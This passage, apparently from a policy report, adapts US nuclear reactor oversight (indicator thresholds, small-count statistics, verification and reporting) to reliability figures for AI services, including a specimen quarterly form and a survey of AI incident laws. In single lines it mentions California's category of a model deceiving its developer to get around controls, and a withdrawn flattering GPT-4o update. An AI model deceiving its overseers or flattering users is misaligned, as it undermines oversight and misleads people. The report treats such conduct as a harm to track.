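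In the model of San Onofre in California, an increase from about 2.5 scrams a year to 6.4 raised the risk of core damage by 1 in 100,000, or roughly 1 in 390,000 for each extra scram. In the NRC's other models, the same increase in risk occurred at between 5 and more than 10 scrams a year, and the staff chose 6 as the threshold. In industry studies, which scaled up nearly every kind of scram, the figure ranged from 4.5 to 70. A single national threshold is therefore stricter for some plants than for others.

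The red threshold hardly matters in practice because a reactor would have to scram about every 12 days to reach it. Travers called it "realistically unachievable".

#### What AI would need

A regulator couldn't yet repeat this calculation for most AI services. It would need an agreed outcome to prevent, like core damage in reactors, and a limit on how much extra risk to accept. It would also need to know how often a failure leads to that outcome, which is the hardest part.

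In the October test of voting information, 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. At that rate, a chatbot answering a million such questions would give 59,000 of these answers. If one user in ten relied on the answer without checking, 5,900 people could lose their chance to vote, compared with 59 if one in a thousand did. Nobody can set a sensible risk threshold when estimates of the harm differ by a factor of a hundred.

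Thresholds are easier to set for narrow products. Suppose a company's agent handles 50,000 refunds a month, a wrong refund costs $40 on average, and later checks catch 80% of the mistakes. Each percentage point of failures then costs $4,000 a month. If the company can accept a loss of $10,000 a month, its threshold is a failure rate of 2.5%.

The NRC left the yellow and red bands blank for power changes because it couldn't link these changes directly to risk. An AI report could likewise have a single threshold for an indicator that can't be linked directly to risk.

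### Whether a 95% rule only ratifies present practice

A threshold that nearly everyone already meets can identify outliers, but it can't show that a whole industry is doing badly. The NRC had a second reason to accept 3.0 as its threshold, because plants' own risk studies had assumed an average of 7.4 scrams a year. An AI regulator that copied the 95% rule would have no such studies to check its threshold against.

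In *Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2000), members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent technical advisers, disagreed about the rule. Some thought the thresholds were too lenient to give early warning, and that plants which were always green would have less reason to improve. Others found the rule somewhat arbitrary but acceptable, because the industry's overall performance was acceptable. A third group wanted a threshold for each plant, based on its own record. They argued that under a national threshold, a very good plant could get much worse without anyone reacting, while a plant with a higher rate but other safety features would come under pressure to lower that rate.

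The thresholds became less informative. In the first year of the new process, about 75% of plants had only green indicators and inspection findings. By the end of 2019, all plants did, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). In 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category (Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*).

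Performance continued to improve for two decades, though not necessarily because of the thresholds, so the fear that plants would stop improving once they were green seems to have been wrong. Some plants also still cross the scram threshold. Lochbaum (2016), in *Reactor Oversight Process*, describes how Salem Unit 2 went into the white band in 2016 after its fourth scram. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, considered this a useful warning before performance had become bad enough to raise the risk.

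A more basic problem with applying the 95% rule to AI services is that there may be too few providers. If a regulator oversees ten, 95% of them is nine and a half. Counting individual models would give a larger sample, but models from one company often share servers and fail together, so they aren't independent.

Basing thresholds on what customers need makes more sense. Several AI contracts already guarantee 99.9% availability, so a regulator could set one threshold at that level, even if most services miss it at first. It could also compare each service with its own past performance to detect when a good service is getting worse.

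### Testing the indicators on known plants

Before using the indicators, the NRC checked them against 17 reactors that its senior managers had already classified as superior, average, declining or on the Watch List. It also reviewed 16 plants that NEI had chosen. The table shows how many of the 33 went outside the green band on three indicators between 1993 and 1997.

| Indicator | Superior (6 plants) | Average (6) | Declining (7) | Watch List (14) |
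|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrams | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Power changes above 20% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Safety system failures | 0 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

The full set of indicators separated the superior plants from the worst. Watch List plants typically had two or three indicators well into the white band, while superior plants had at most one. Average plants were much harder to distinguish. The only plants with any indicator in the yellow band were the two reactors at Point Beach in Wisconsin, because of their emergency power supplies, and the managers had rated both as average.

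Scram counts alone missed nearly two thirds of the Watch List plants, and the results depended heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of three scrams a year, nine plants were outside green. The number would have been 13 with a threshold of two and only five with a threshold of four.

The indicators were also a weak early warning. In the year before they went on the Watch List, six of the 14 plants were outside green for safety system failures, three for power changes and none for scrams. The staff looked at 11 events that had brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage, and found an indicator outside green in the year before only four of them.

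The managers' ratings were open to question, and some plants were on the list for design faults that no indicator covered. Even so, an AI regulator should run a test like this before it sets thresholds. It would need past data and an independent judgement of each service, perhaps from large customers who record their own failed jobs. If the indicators separated only the best services from the worst, the regulator should publish broad groups rather than a ranking.

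### What small counts can show

#### Scrams

If scrams happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of getting exactly *k* of them follows the Poisson formula:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here *m* is the expected number of scrams. For a reactor that runs for 8,000 hours with a true rate of 1 scram per 7,000 hours, *m* is 8,000 ÷ 7,000, or 1.14. With a true rate of 3, *m* is 3.43. Three scrams in 8,000 hours give a reported rate of 2.6 and four give 3.5, so the reactor exceeds the threshold of 3.0 only if it has at least four scrams.

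| Scrams in 8,000 hours | Reported rate | Chance if the true rate is 1 | Chance if the true rate is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31.9% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 36.4% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 7.9% | 21.8% |
| 4 or more | 3.5 or more | 2.9% | 44.8% |

The reactor with a true rate of 1 has about a 3% chance of going into the white band by bad luck in any one year, and about a one in four chance of doing so at least once in ten separate years. The reactor with a true rate of 3 has a 55% chance of staying green. Even one with a true rate of 6, where yellow begins, would stay green about 9% of the time.

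With three years of data, or 24,000 hours, the good reactor's chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of missing the reactor with a rate of 6 falls below 1%. But if a reactor's true rate is exactly at the threshold, its measured rate will be on the wrong side about half the time, however many years of data there are.

#### Rollbacks

Forced rollbacks are about as rare as scrams used to be, so their yearly counts also vary widely by chance. A provider with a true rate of two a year has a 14% chance of having none in a given year and a 14% chance of having four or more.

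Comparing two providers is harder still. In the earlier example, Provider A had three rollbacks in 60 releases and Provider B had two in 10. If every release had the same chance of being rolled back, B's ten releases would include at least two of the five rollbacks about 15% of the time. The difference gives some reason to suspect that B's releases are less reliable, but it is far from proof.

#### A clean record

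Observing no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit, which is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After one failure the limit is about 4.7 ÷ n, and after two it is about 6.3 ÷ n.

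| Clean record | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8,000 critical hours without a scram | 2.6 per 7,000 hours |
| 10 releases without a rollback | 26% of releases |
| 60 releases without a rollback | 5% of releases |
| 300 tasks without a failure | 1% of tasks |
| 10,000 tasks without a severe failure | 0.03% of tasks |

(With only ten releases the shortcut gives 30%, so the table uses the exact formula.)

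A year without scrams therefore can't rule out a scram rate close to the threshold. Similarly, a test of 10,000 tasks with no severe failures can't rule out 300 severe failures a month in a service that handles a million tasks monthly. To show that severe failures affect fewer than one task in a million, a provider would need about three million independent trials with no severe failures. If the 10,000 tasks were 100 questions asked 100 times each, they would not be independent, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

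One remedy is to combine rare events into a single indicator. The NRC originally planned separate indicators for three kinds of emergency decision. It merged them when it realised that a plant would have only about 60 opportunities a year in total, including five for recommending how to protect the public.

#### Success rates and availability

The drill indicator is also a warning about the wrong formula. The NRC estimated an average success rate of 96% from 1,410 past opportunities. It took the square root of that percentage, 9.7, as the standard deviation, subtracted it and rounded up to a threshold of 90%. The agency admits that this may not be rigorous. The usual formula for a success rate *p* over *n* independent opportunities is:

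Standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a plant with 120 opportunities in two years, this formula gives a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. A score of 90% is therefore nearly four standard deviations below the average, rather than less than one. Mistakes in the same drill probably aren't independent, so the real spread is wider than 1.7 points. An AI provider should still start from this formula when it sets a limit for a test.

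Availability has these problems too, even for a large service that handles many requests, because requests fail in batches. Suppose a service has a three-hour outage every two months on average, at random. It will have no outage in 61% of months and at least two in 9%. With steady traffic, its availability in a 30-day month will vary between 100%, 99.6% and lower values, although nothing about the service has changed. A figure for the past year is a better basis for a threshold than a monthly one, and the number of outages should appear beside it.

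Adding more indicators creates more false alarms. If a report has 16 independent indicators and each has a 3% chance of flagging a sound service, at least one will flag it 39% of the time.

### Comparing services when models and users differ

Even reactors aren't fully comparable. Palo Verde in Arizona lacked a backup cooling method that similar plants had, so losing the normal method was more dangerous there. Travers therefore wanted the plant to have its own threshold. The public table in NRC's *PI Summary* has one code for a unique design and another for insufficient data. An AI report needs similar codes so that readers don't mistake a blank for a zero.

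A reactor stays much the same from one year to the next, but an AI provider may replace its model every month. Each version would then run for about 730 hours, far below the 2,400 that the NRC requires before it shows a scram rate. Thresholds should therefore apply to the product in one channel, whichever version is running, and the graph should show the date of every change. This record reflects the service customers experience, and a provider can't reset it by releasing a new model.

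To tell whether the new version is better, the provider has to run both versions on the same cases. It would have to grade about 6,700 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. Keeping a year-old version for internal tests would also help, because its results on the current cases would show whether the cases had become harder.

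Differences between users can reverse a comparison altogether, as in this constructed example.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on simple tasks | 2% | 1% |
| Failure rate on difficult tasks | 12% | 10% |
| Share of tasks that are difficult | 10% | 50% |
| Overall failure rate | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Overall rate if half of each provider's tasks were difficult | 7.0% | 5.5% |

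B is better at both kinds of task but looks worse overall. This could easily happen, because customers tend to give their hardest work to the service they trust most. Anyone comparing providers should therefore apply the same mix of tasks to all of them. This works only if providers agree on which tasks are difficult. A provider that classifies its own tasks could move the ones it fails into the difficult group and improve its results in both groups.

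The advisory committee suggested that similar plants could share thresholds, and general chatbots, programming agents and models that customers use through an API could each have their own. NEI warns against using its indicator guideline for anything except reporting to the NRC. Ranking AI services would likewise take more careful work than setting warning thresholds, because a ranking has to distinguish between services in the middle of the range.

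### One index or separate figures

INPO and WANO each combine their indicators into a single index. WANO's covers 12 areas, including scrams, water chemistry and industrial accidents. An index makes it easy to follow a whole industry. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the lower-quartile score of American plants on INPO's index is now higher than the median was in 2006. But someone who sees only the index can't tell whether a plant improved because it had fewer scrams or fewer injuries.

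Besides the index, WANO looks at around 60 separate indicators every quarter, including signs of growing maintenance backlogs, and by the end of 2025 it was doing this at more than 400 reactors (NucNet). It also gives each plant a single confidential rating after a peer review, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). A manager who receives such a rating can ask how it was reached, which a customer reading a public score usually can't do.

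Any index needs weights. *Chapter 6 Weights*, an online chapter about an index with 27 indicators, warns that equal weights can count the same thing twice when indicators are correlated. Suppose an AI index gives equal weight to availability, unplanned loss, forced loss rate, rollback rate and failure rate. The first three all get worse in an outage, so downtime would make up 60% of the score.

Changing the weights can also change which service ranks first. If one service scores 95 for availability, 90 for rollbacks and 55 for correct answers, and another scores 80 on all three, both average 80. Doubling the weight of availability raises the first service's average to 84, while doubling the weight of correct answers instead lowers it to 74. Reporting the three scores separately lets users choose their own weights, which might reasonably differ between a bank and a student.

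The NRC once gave plants overall letter grades, from A for exceptional to C for acceptable. Lochbaum points out that Three Mile Island had B's before its accident. The present system keeps the indicators separate but treats several poor results as worse than one. Risk modelling of the Brunswick plant in North Carolina supports treating them this way. In the model, core damage frequency rose by less than 1 in a million per year with all the modelled indicators at their white thresholds, but by 14 to 21 in a million per year with all of them at their yellow thresholds, which is more than the increase used to set any one yellow threshold.

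Combining figures is safer when they share a unit. In 2006 the NRC began adding together the unavailability and unreliability of each important safety system, after converting both into their effect on the plant's core damage frequency. An AI report can similarly add unanswered requests to the extra wrong answers during a quality fault, because both count requests that the service failed to answer correctly. But it has no common unit for adding a rollback to an hour of downtime.

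## Collecting, checking and publishing the figures

Every quarter, the operator of each American reactor sends the NRC a small data file, due by the 21st of the month after the quarter ends. The NRC calculates the indicators and publishes them on its website. An AI regulator could copy most of this cheaply, although some of the checking depends on inspectors who work at the plant every day.

### From plant records to a public page

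The file contains raw numbers for the latest quarter, such as scrams and critical hours, along with any changes to earlier data. Operators prepare it in software that INPO runs, so the same records can serve both the industry's programme and the regulator's. Some indicators describe a whole site, and the operator repeats the site's value for each reactor there, so anyone adding up national totals has to avoid counting that value more than once.

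The NRC emails the file back, usually within two working days, so that the operator can check that it arrived intact. Under NEI's guideline, if correcting an error in the data itself would move an indicator across a threshold, the operator should send an amended report as soon as practical. Otherwise, the correction can wait until the next quarterly file.

When the counting rules change, operators don't have to recalculate old data. This saves work, but a graph that covers several years may mix two definitions, so it should mark the date of the change.

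Operators can attach comments, which the NRC publishes beside the figures. They must comment when an indicator crosses a threshold, when they revise old data, and when data are missing. The comments should be short and clear enough for the general public. They let operators explain a bad quarter without changing the figures.

### Settling disputed cases

Even detailed rules leave some cases open. In 2026, an automatic power reduction at Hatch Unit 2 in Georgia levelled off just short of the 20% that counts as a power change. Operators then held the reactor between about 78% and 82% of full power to allow for xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a reduction. If the reactor had started at full power, a drop to 78% would be a 22% change, which is large enough to count.

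The industry opposes including the later effects of xenon, according to NRC's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026). NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) listed the question as under review on 23 April.

A plant first tries to settle such a question with the NRC's regional office. If that fails, it submits the question to a joint working group of NRC and industry staff. The NRC publishes the approved answer, which becomes part of the guideline for every plant. The 2013 revision lists 30 questions from about three and a half years, including three that the plants withdrew.

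An AI scheme would need something similar from the first quarter. Providers will disagree about whether a changed setting is a release, or whether two withdrawals had the same cause. If each provider settles these questions privately, their figures will gradually stop being comparable, even though all claim to follow the same rules.

### Voluntary figures that have to be accurate

No regulation requires plants to submit their indicators. But according to NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), any they do submit must be complete and accurate in all material respects, under the same federal rule that covers other information plants give the agency.

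A plant would gain very little by refusing to take part. According to NRC's *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026), if a plant sends nothing or its data can't be trusted, NRC staff can collect the numbers themselves from logs and event reports, or carry out extra inspections to make up for the missing indicator.

The same procedure applies to major errors, meaning those that kept an indicator on the wrong side of a threshold, and to errors that a plant repeatedly fails to fix within four quarters. The NRC first tries to resolve the problem with the operator. If that doesn't work, it sends a letter and turns the indicator grey on its website, with a "D" for discrepant. The NRC restores the colour only when it is satisfied that the plant can report correctly. This is a good sanction for an AI regulator to copy, because it warns readers about the figure without assuming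 that the provider lied.

### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms changed

Until 2026, the NRC's routine inspection programme included a separate task for checking the indicators. Under the NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2024), inspectors compared the number of scrams in a plant's indicator data with the number in its event reports, which plants must file under a different rule. To hide a scram, a plant would therefore have had to omit it from both records. Inspectors also verified the critical hours.

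The reforms reduced this checking in stages:

- From July 2025, inspectors generally did the minimum number of checks in each inspection procedure, where they had previously aimed for an average number.
- In March 2026 the commissioners approved the end of the separate verification procedure.
- From July 2026, the NRC's manual told inspectors to check reactor safety indicators when an event at the plant might affect them. Specialist inspectors check the indicators for emergency planning, radiation and security during their own visits.
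- In September 2026, NRC's *Change Notice 26-038* (2026) confirmed that the old procedure was for reference only and that using it was optional.

NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) gives the staff's reasons. In 25 years, inspectors had found very few violations through this procedure, and very few of those moved an indicator across a threshold. Inspectors said the procedure took more time than its safety value justified. Plants also crossed thresholds less often, with the average yearly number of indicators outside the green band 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

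These are reasonable grounds for spending less time on checks, but they don't show the checks were unnecessary. Operators knew somebody would compare their figures with the event reports, which may be one reason the figures were usually right.

Checking after an event works well for scrams because an inspector on site is very unlikely to miss one. It works less well for figures that accumulate without a noticeable event, such as the hours in a denominator. The commissioners have asked for an assessment of all the changes, and the staff expect to finish it in December 2028. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) allows the agency to increase inspections again if safety declines significantly.

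An AI regulator should start with the older system of regular checks, because it has no 25-year record of accurate reporting to rely on and no inspectors at the provider's offices who would hear about an unreported fault.

NRC staff originally planned to replace the indicators with a new set that covered more of each plant's work. They dropped the idea soon after starting, because industry representatives pointed out that the agency already had access to plant data it could use to plan inspections. The staff now review indicators one at a time. In 2026 NEI asked the agency to remove two, the count of complicated scrams and the index of safety system performance.

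In a paper on the NRC's website, the industry argues that the first of these indicators adds nothing because the scram rate already includes every complicated scram. The rate does include them, but someone who saw only that rate couldn't tell a plant with two uneventful scrams from one that lost its feedwater both times.

### What happens after a threshold is crossed

One indicator in the white band is enough to bring extra inspectors to a plant. They start with the operator's own investigation. Under NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), they check how long the problem existed, whether staff missed earlier chances to find it, whether the operator identified the underlying causes, and whether the repairs will keep it from happening again. They don't have to repeat the whole investigation, but they must do more than confirm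 that a report was written.

Few plants now reach this stage. The five reactors that missed the top category in 2025 each had only one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The NRC also gives plants a reason to look for their own faults. When a plant discovers a problem that inspectors then rate as white, it gets a lighter follow-up than if the NRC had found it. This applies to inspection findings, not to indicators, but the idea would suit AI services because a provider that stops looking for quality faults will report fewer of them.

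### Public figures and confidential ratings

The NRC publishes nearly all its indicators. INPO and WANO collect similar data and publish industry averages, but they give their assessments of individual plants to the operators in confidence. INPO's ratings are still known among chief executives, and the utilities' own insurer has used them in setting premiums.

A federal appeals court in Washington protected this arrangement in 1992, when it ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* that the NRC could withhold reports INPO had given it voluntarily. The judges reasoned that companies would be less willing to share such material if the public could then demand it.

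The case for confidentiality is that people speak more freely. A manager may tell visiting engineers from another plant that the maintenance team is badly led, but not if the remark could appear in a newspaper. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power. They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. The threat of a fine, for example, gives people a reason not to report mistakes.

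Publishing the figures lets outsiders check both the data and the regulator. With public data and fixed thresholds, anyone can see when the agency ought to act, which was impossible under the old Watch List. People who live near a plant, and who take no part in INPO's meetings, can also follow that plant's record.

It is sensible to publish counts and keep candid opinions private. Many people already know about a scram or a three-hour outage, so publishing it does little to discourage frankness. An engineer's view of why the team keeps making mistakes is more useful if it stays between colleagues. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, share some safety information, but the group doesn't inspect or rate their services as INPO does with nuclear plants. Public counts matter more for AI than for nuclear power because the AI industry has no strong private system to back them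 up.

### What AI law already requires

According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws. All these rules require a report only when a particular event occurs, so none of them produces a regular failure rate.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure. Providers must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The reporting requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed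 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The postponement also delays most Article 73 reports.

Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as having "systemic risk", have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days for companies that sign it, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model. These companies also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

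#### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model, or its theft, that leads to death or injury
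- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without naming the companies. Large developers also send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. This schedule is the closest any of these laws comes to the nuclear timetable, but the summaries contain assessments rather than counts.

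New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The governor signed it in December 2025, and after amendments it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has produced no reports as of early December 2026.

#### The EU's rules for finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the software research programme of the same name) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must report major computer incidents, including those that start at a supplier. An AI service's failure can therefore lead to a report, which the financial firm files rather than the AI provider.

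An incident that affects critical services is major if it crosses at least two of several thresholds. One is crossed when the incident affects more than 10% of the service's clients or more than 100,000 of them, and another when a service that supports a critical function is down for more than two hours. If an AI system that checks payments fails for three hours and blocks 250,000 of a bank's 2 million users, the incident crosses both thresholds. The bank must then notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning about it. An interim report is due within 72 hours and a final one about a month later.

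The bank reports how many clients and transactions the incident affected and what percentage of the total they were, here 12.5% of clients. This law is the only one of these that routinely requires denominators. But the figures cover only a single incident, and the bank does not report incidents below the thresholds or the hours in which the system worked.

#### Single events or rates

| Law | First deadline | Status in early December 2026 | What it yields |
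|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Mostly postponed to 2027 or 2028 | Single events |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force | Single events |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours | In force | Single events, then an annual summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 | Single events |
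| EU finance rules | 4 hours after classification | In force | Single events, with the share of clients and transactions affected |

These laws deal with severe harm, and most of the failures an indicator would count are far below their thresholds. For instance, the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew wouldn't have been a critical safety incident under California's law unless it had led to one of the listed harms.

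*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes a standard set of fields for compulsory reports, including near misses, the duration and frequency of harm, and the size of the exposed population. These would make individual reports much more useful, but they wouldn't fill the gap, because a provider with no incidents for three months would still file nothing. A reader couldn't tell whether it had answered a billion requests without trouble or had hardly any customers.

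### California's count of self-driving failures

California has tried requiring companies to report failures along with a measure of use. From the mid-2010s, companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year how often the cars had left autonomous mode for safety reasons and how many miles they had driven. Companies had to count a "disengagement" if the technology failed or if the test driver had to take control immediately for safety.

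The second half of that definition caused most of the problems, because test drivers take over for many reasons and each company decided afterwards which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Apple, for example, counted every takeover until mid-2018 and recorded about 76,500 in 24,600 miles, or roughly three per mile. It then counted only "important" ones and recorded 28 in the next 56,100 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. The rate fell by a factor of about 6,000, mainly because Apple had changed what it counted.

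Companies also drove in different places. Disengagements are less likely on an empty suburban road than in central San Francisco, and a company could do its hardest tests in another state, where they didn't count. Small counts made the rates more uncertain. For 2019 Baidu reported 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050, while Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. Six events are too few to show that Baidu was ahead, because its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000.

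Publishing a ranking may have had a worse effect, because a company that wants a low figure has a reason to tell test drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. The nuclear industry raised the same objection to counting manual scrams. The reports also covered only vehicles under a testing permit, so the count no longer applied to cars that a company moved to a permit for commercial service.

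The DMV has since moved away from this measure. Under rules it proposed in April 2025 and adopted with revisions a year later, companies report more specific events, such as system failures that affect driving, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. A vehicle's instruments can record hard braking without anyone judging whether a takeover was necessary. Hard braking is still an imperfect sign of failure, since a car should brake hard to avoid hitting a child.

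For AI services, the nearest equivalent of a disengagement is a person stepping in to correct an agent. The number of these interventions would be a poor basis for comparing companies, because careful customers step in more often. Unanswered requests and withdrawn releases leave clearer records.

### A specimen quarterly form

The form below is for a hypothetical service, and no provider currently files anything like it. It covers one product in one channel for the third quarter. The top would list the provider, product, channel and region, the edition of the counting rules, and every model version in use, with its start and end dates.

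| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Hours in the quarter | 2,208 |
| Expected valid requests | 3,000 million |
| Valid requests answered | 2,961 million |
| Planned losses | 5 million |
| Outage extensions | 2 million |
| Forced losses from faults | 16 million |
| Forced losses from lack of capacity | 9 million |
| External losses | 7 million |
| Extra wrong answers during quality faults (estimate) | 3.9 million |
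| Releases: models; instructions and settings; serving software | 1; 14; 220 |
| Forced rollbacks; forced fixes | 1; 1 |
| Precautionary withdrawals; government orders | 1; 0 |
| Test tasks: attempted; failed; severe failures; refused | 12,000; 480; 6; 240 |

The regulator would calculate the indicators from these entries, as the NRC does:

- Unplanned loss: (2 + 16 + 9) ÷ 3,000 = 0.9%, or 1.0% with the quality faults
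- Forced loss rate: (16 + 9) ÷ (3,000 − 5 − 2) = 0.8%
- Availability: 2,961 ÷ 3,000 = 98.7%
- Failure rate on the test: 480 ÷ 12,000 = 4.0%, with severe failures at 0.05%

The rollback rate needs four quarters of data, because a single quarter falls short of the 2,400-hour minimum.

#### Event records and cause codes

The totals need a list of events behind them. A reasonable threshold for listing an event would be a loss of 0.01% of the quarter's expected requests, which for this service is 300,000 requests, or about 13 minutes of complete outage at average traffic. The provider would also record every rollback and forced fix, however small. Each record would give a permanent identifier, the number of requests lost, and the times when the fault began, the provider detected it, the provider announced it and the last customer recovered.

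A two-letter code would be enough for most purposes.

| First letter: type of loss | Second letter: direct cause |
|---|---|
| P: planned | M: model version |
| E: outage extension | I: instruction or setting |
| F: forced | S: serving software |
| X: external | H: hardware or network |
| | C: lack of capacity |
| | V: outside supplier |
| | U: unknown |

The error that customers saw should go in a separate field. The Gemini disruption, in which a configuration change led to overload errors, would have the code FI and the symptom "overload". The form should also have a field for a second cause, which the nuclear records lack.

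#### Corrections

Twenty-one days after the end of the quarter is enough time to count unanswered requests but may not be enough to find quality faults. Anthropic took more than a month to reverse the lower effort setting in Claude Code, and a fault like that could begin in one quarter and be discovered in the next. The provider should therefore treat the first version of the form as provisional and correct it for at least a year. Each correction would show the old figure, the new one, the date, the reason and whether the indicator changed band. If a correction moves the indicator across a threshold, the provider should file it immediately, as a nuclear operator does.

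#### Who could check it

No single auditor could check everything. An accounting or engineering firm with access to the request logs could recalculate the totals and test a sample of the records. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if 300 requests that the provider recorded as answered all turn out to be genuine, up to 1% of such records could still be false, which is more than the total unplanned loss in the specimen. A clean sample of 3,000 lowers that limit to 0.1%.

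A provider's logs don't include requests that never reached its servers. To detect these failures, a regulator could send its own test requests from several places every few minutes. Large customers and the cloud companies that resell models have records of their failed requests, so an auditor could compare their counts with the provider's. An outside body would hold the hidden test cases and grade a share of the answers.

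Matching reports from several sources also gives a rough idea of how many events go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. An AI regulator could make a similar estimate from the outages that customers reported but the provider didn't. For the most serious events, Dixon and Frase recommend an independent investigation agency, which could look for causes that weren't apparent when the company filed its report.

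The provider should also be legally responsible for the accuracy of its figures, as nuclear operators are. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a false figure can do little more than point it out.

#### Keeping traffic figures secret

A reactor's rated power is public, so its operator reveals little by publishing lost output. But competitors could use an AI provider's request counts to infer how fast a product is growing, how much it may earn, and whether a price cut worked. If the product has a few large customers, a sudden fall in requests could reveal that one of them had left.

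This concern is legitimate, though companies sometimes disclose their traffic. In July 2025, when its traffic was growing rapidly, Google announced that it was processing more than 980 trillion tokens a month.

To keep the total number of requests secret, the public version of the form would have to leave out both the request totals and the number of requests lost, and give losses only as percentages of expected requests. If a provider reported 27 million unplanned losses and an unplanned loss of 0.9%, anyone could divide the first figure by the second and get the total of 3 billion requests.

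The regulator and the auditor would still receive the raw numbers in confidence. This has precedents in SB 53, which exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and in the 1992 ruling, which protected material that companies had given the NRC voluntarily.

Under this arrangement, readers couldn't combine two providers' figures or work out how much a small product's percentage might vary by chance. The regulator could partly make up for this by publishing a broad size band, such as 1 to 10 billion requests a quarter, and releasing the exact totals after two years. Releases, rollbacks, hours and test results reveal much less about traffic, so the provider should publish those counts in full from the start.

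## Whether good reliability figures indicate a safe system

An AI provider could file accurate, good reliability figures every quarter, and its customers might still ask whether the service is safe. Nuclear regulators, operators and critics have argued for decades over whether good figures show that a plant is safe.

### The case that reliable plants are safe plants

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued in its 2020 report that "a well-run plant is a safe plant". American reactors had averaged capacity factors above 90% for two decades, with a record 93.4% in 2018. The average refuelling outage had shrunk to about a third of its length in the 1990s. Unplanned scrams had fallen from 285 in 1988 to 44 in 2018.

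The report also proposes a mechanism. An accident can begin with an ordinary disturbance, such as a scram, if the equipment that should then cool the fuel also fails. Reliable equipment makes a plant safer by making both disturbances and cooling failures rarer, and it also raises output.

To estimate this effect, the institute used the NRC's risk models for six plant designs. It ran each model with recent data on disturbances and equipment failures, then again with data from around the early 1990s. The calculated frequency of core damage was 2.7 to 6.8 times lower with the recent data, and 4.3 times lower on average. For one common Westinghouse design, it fell from about 1 in 10,000 per year to 1 in 69,000. Fewer disturbances alone reduced the frequency by a factor of 3.0 on average, and more reliable equipment by a factor of 2.1.

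This is better evidence than two trends that move together, because the models trace how fewer scrams would reduce risk. Better managers, stricter regulators and lessons from past accidents could have improved both output and safety without either affecting the other, and the institute itself credits several of these causes. The institute has an obvious interest in the result, but it didn't build the models.

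Plant risk models calculate risk from scram and failure rates, so their results can't independently confirm that those rates are a good guide to safety. The models also assume that the plant complies fully with the regulations and its licence, so if it has a serious violation that nobody has noticed, the calculated risk will be too low.

### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

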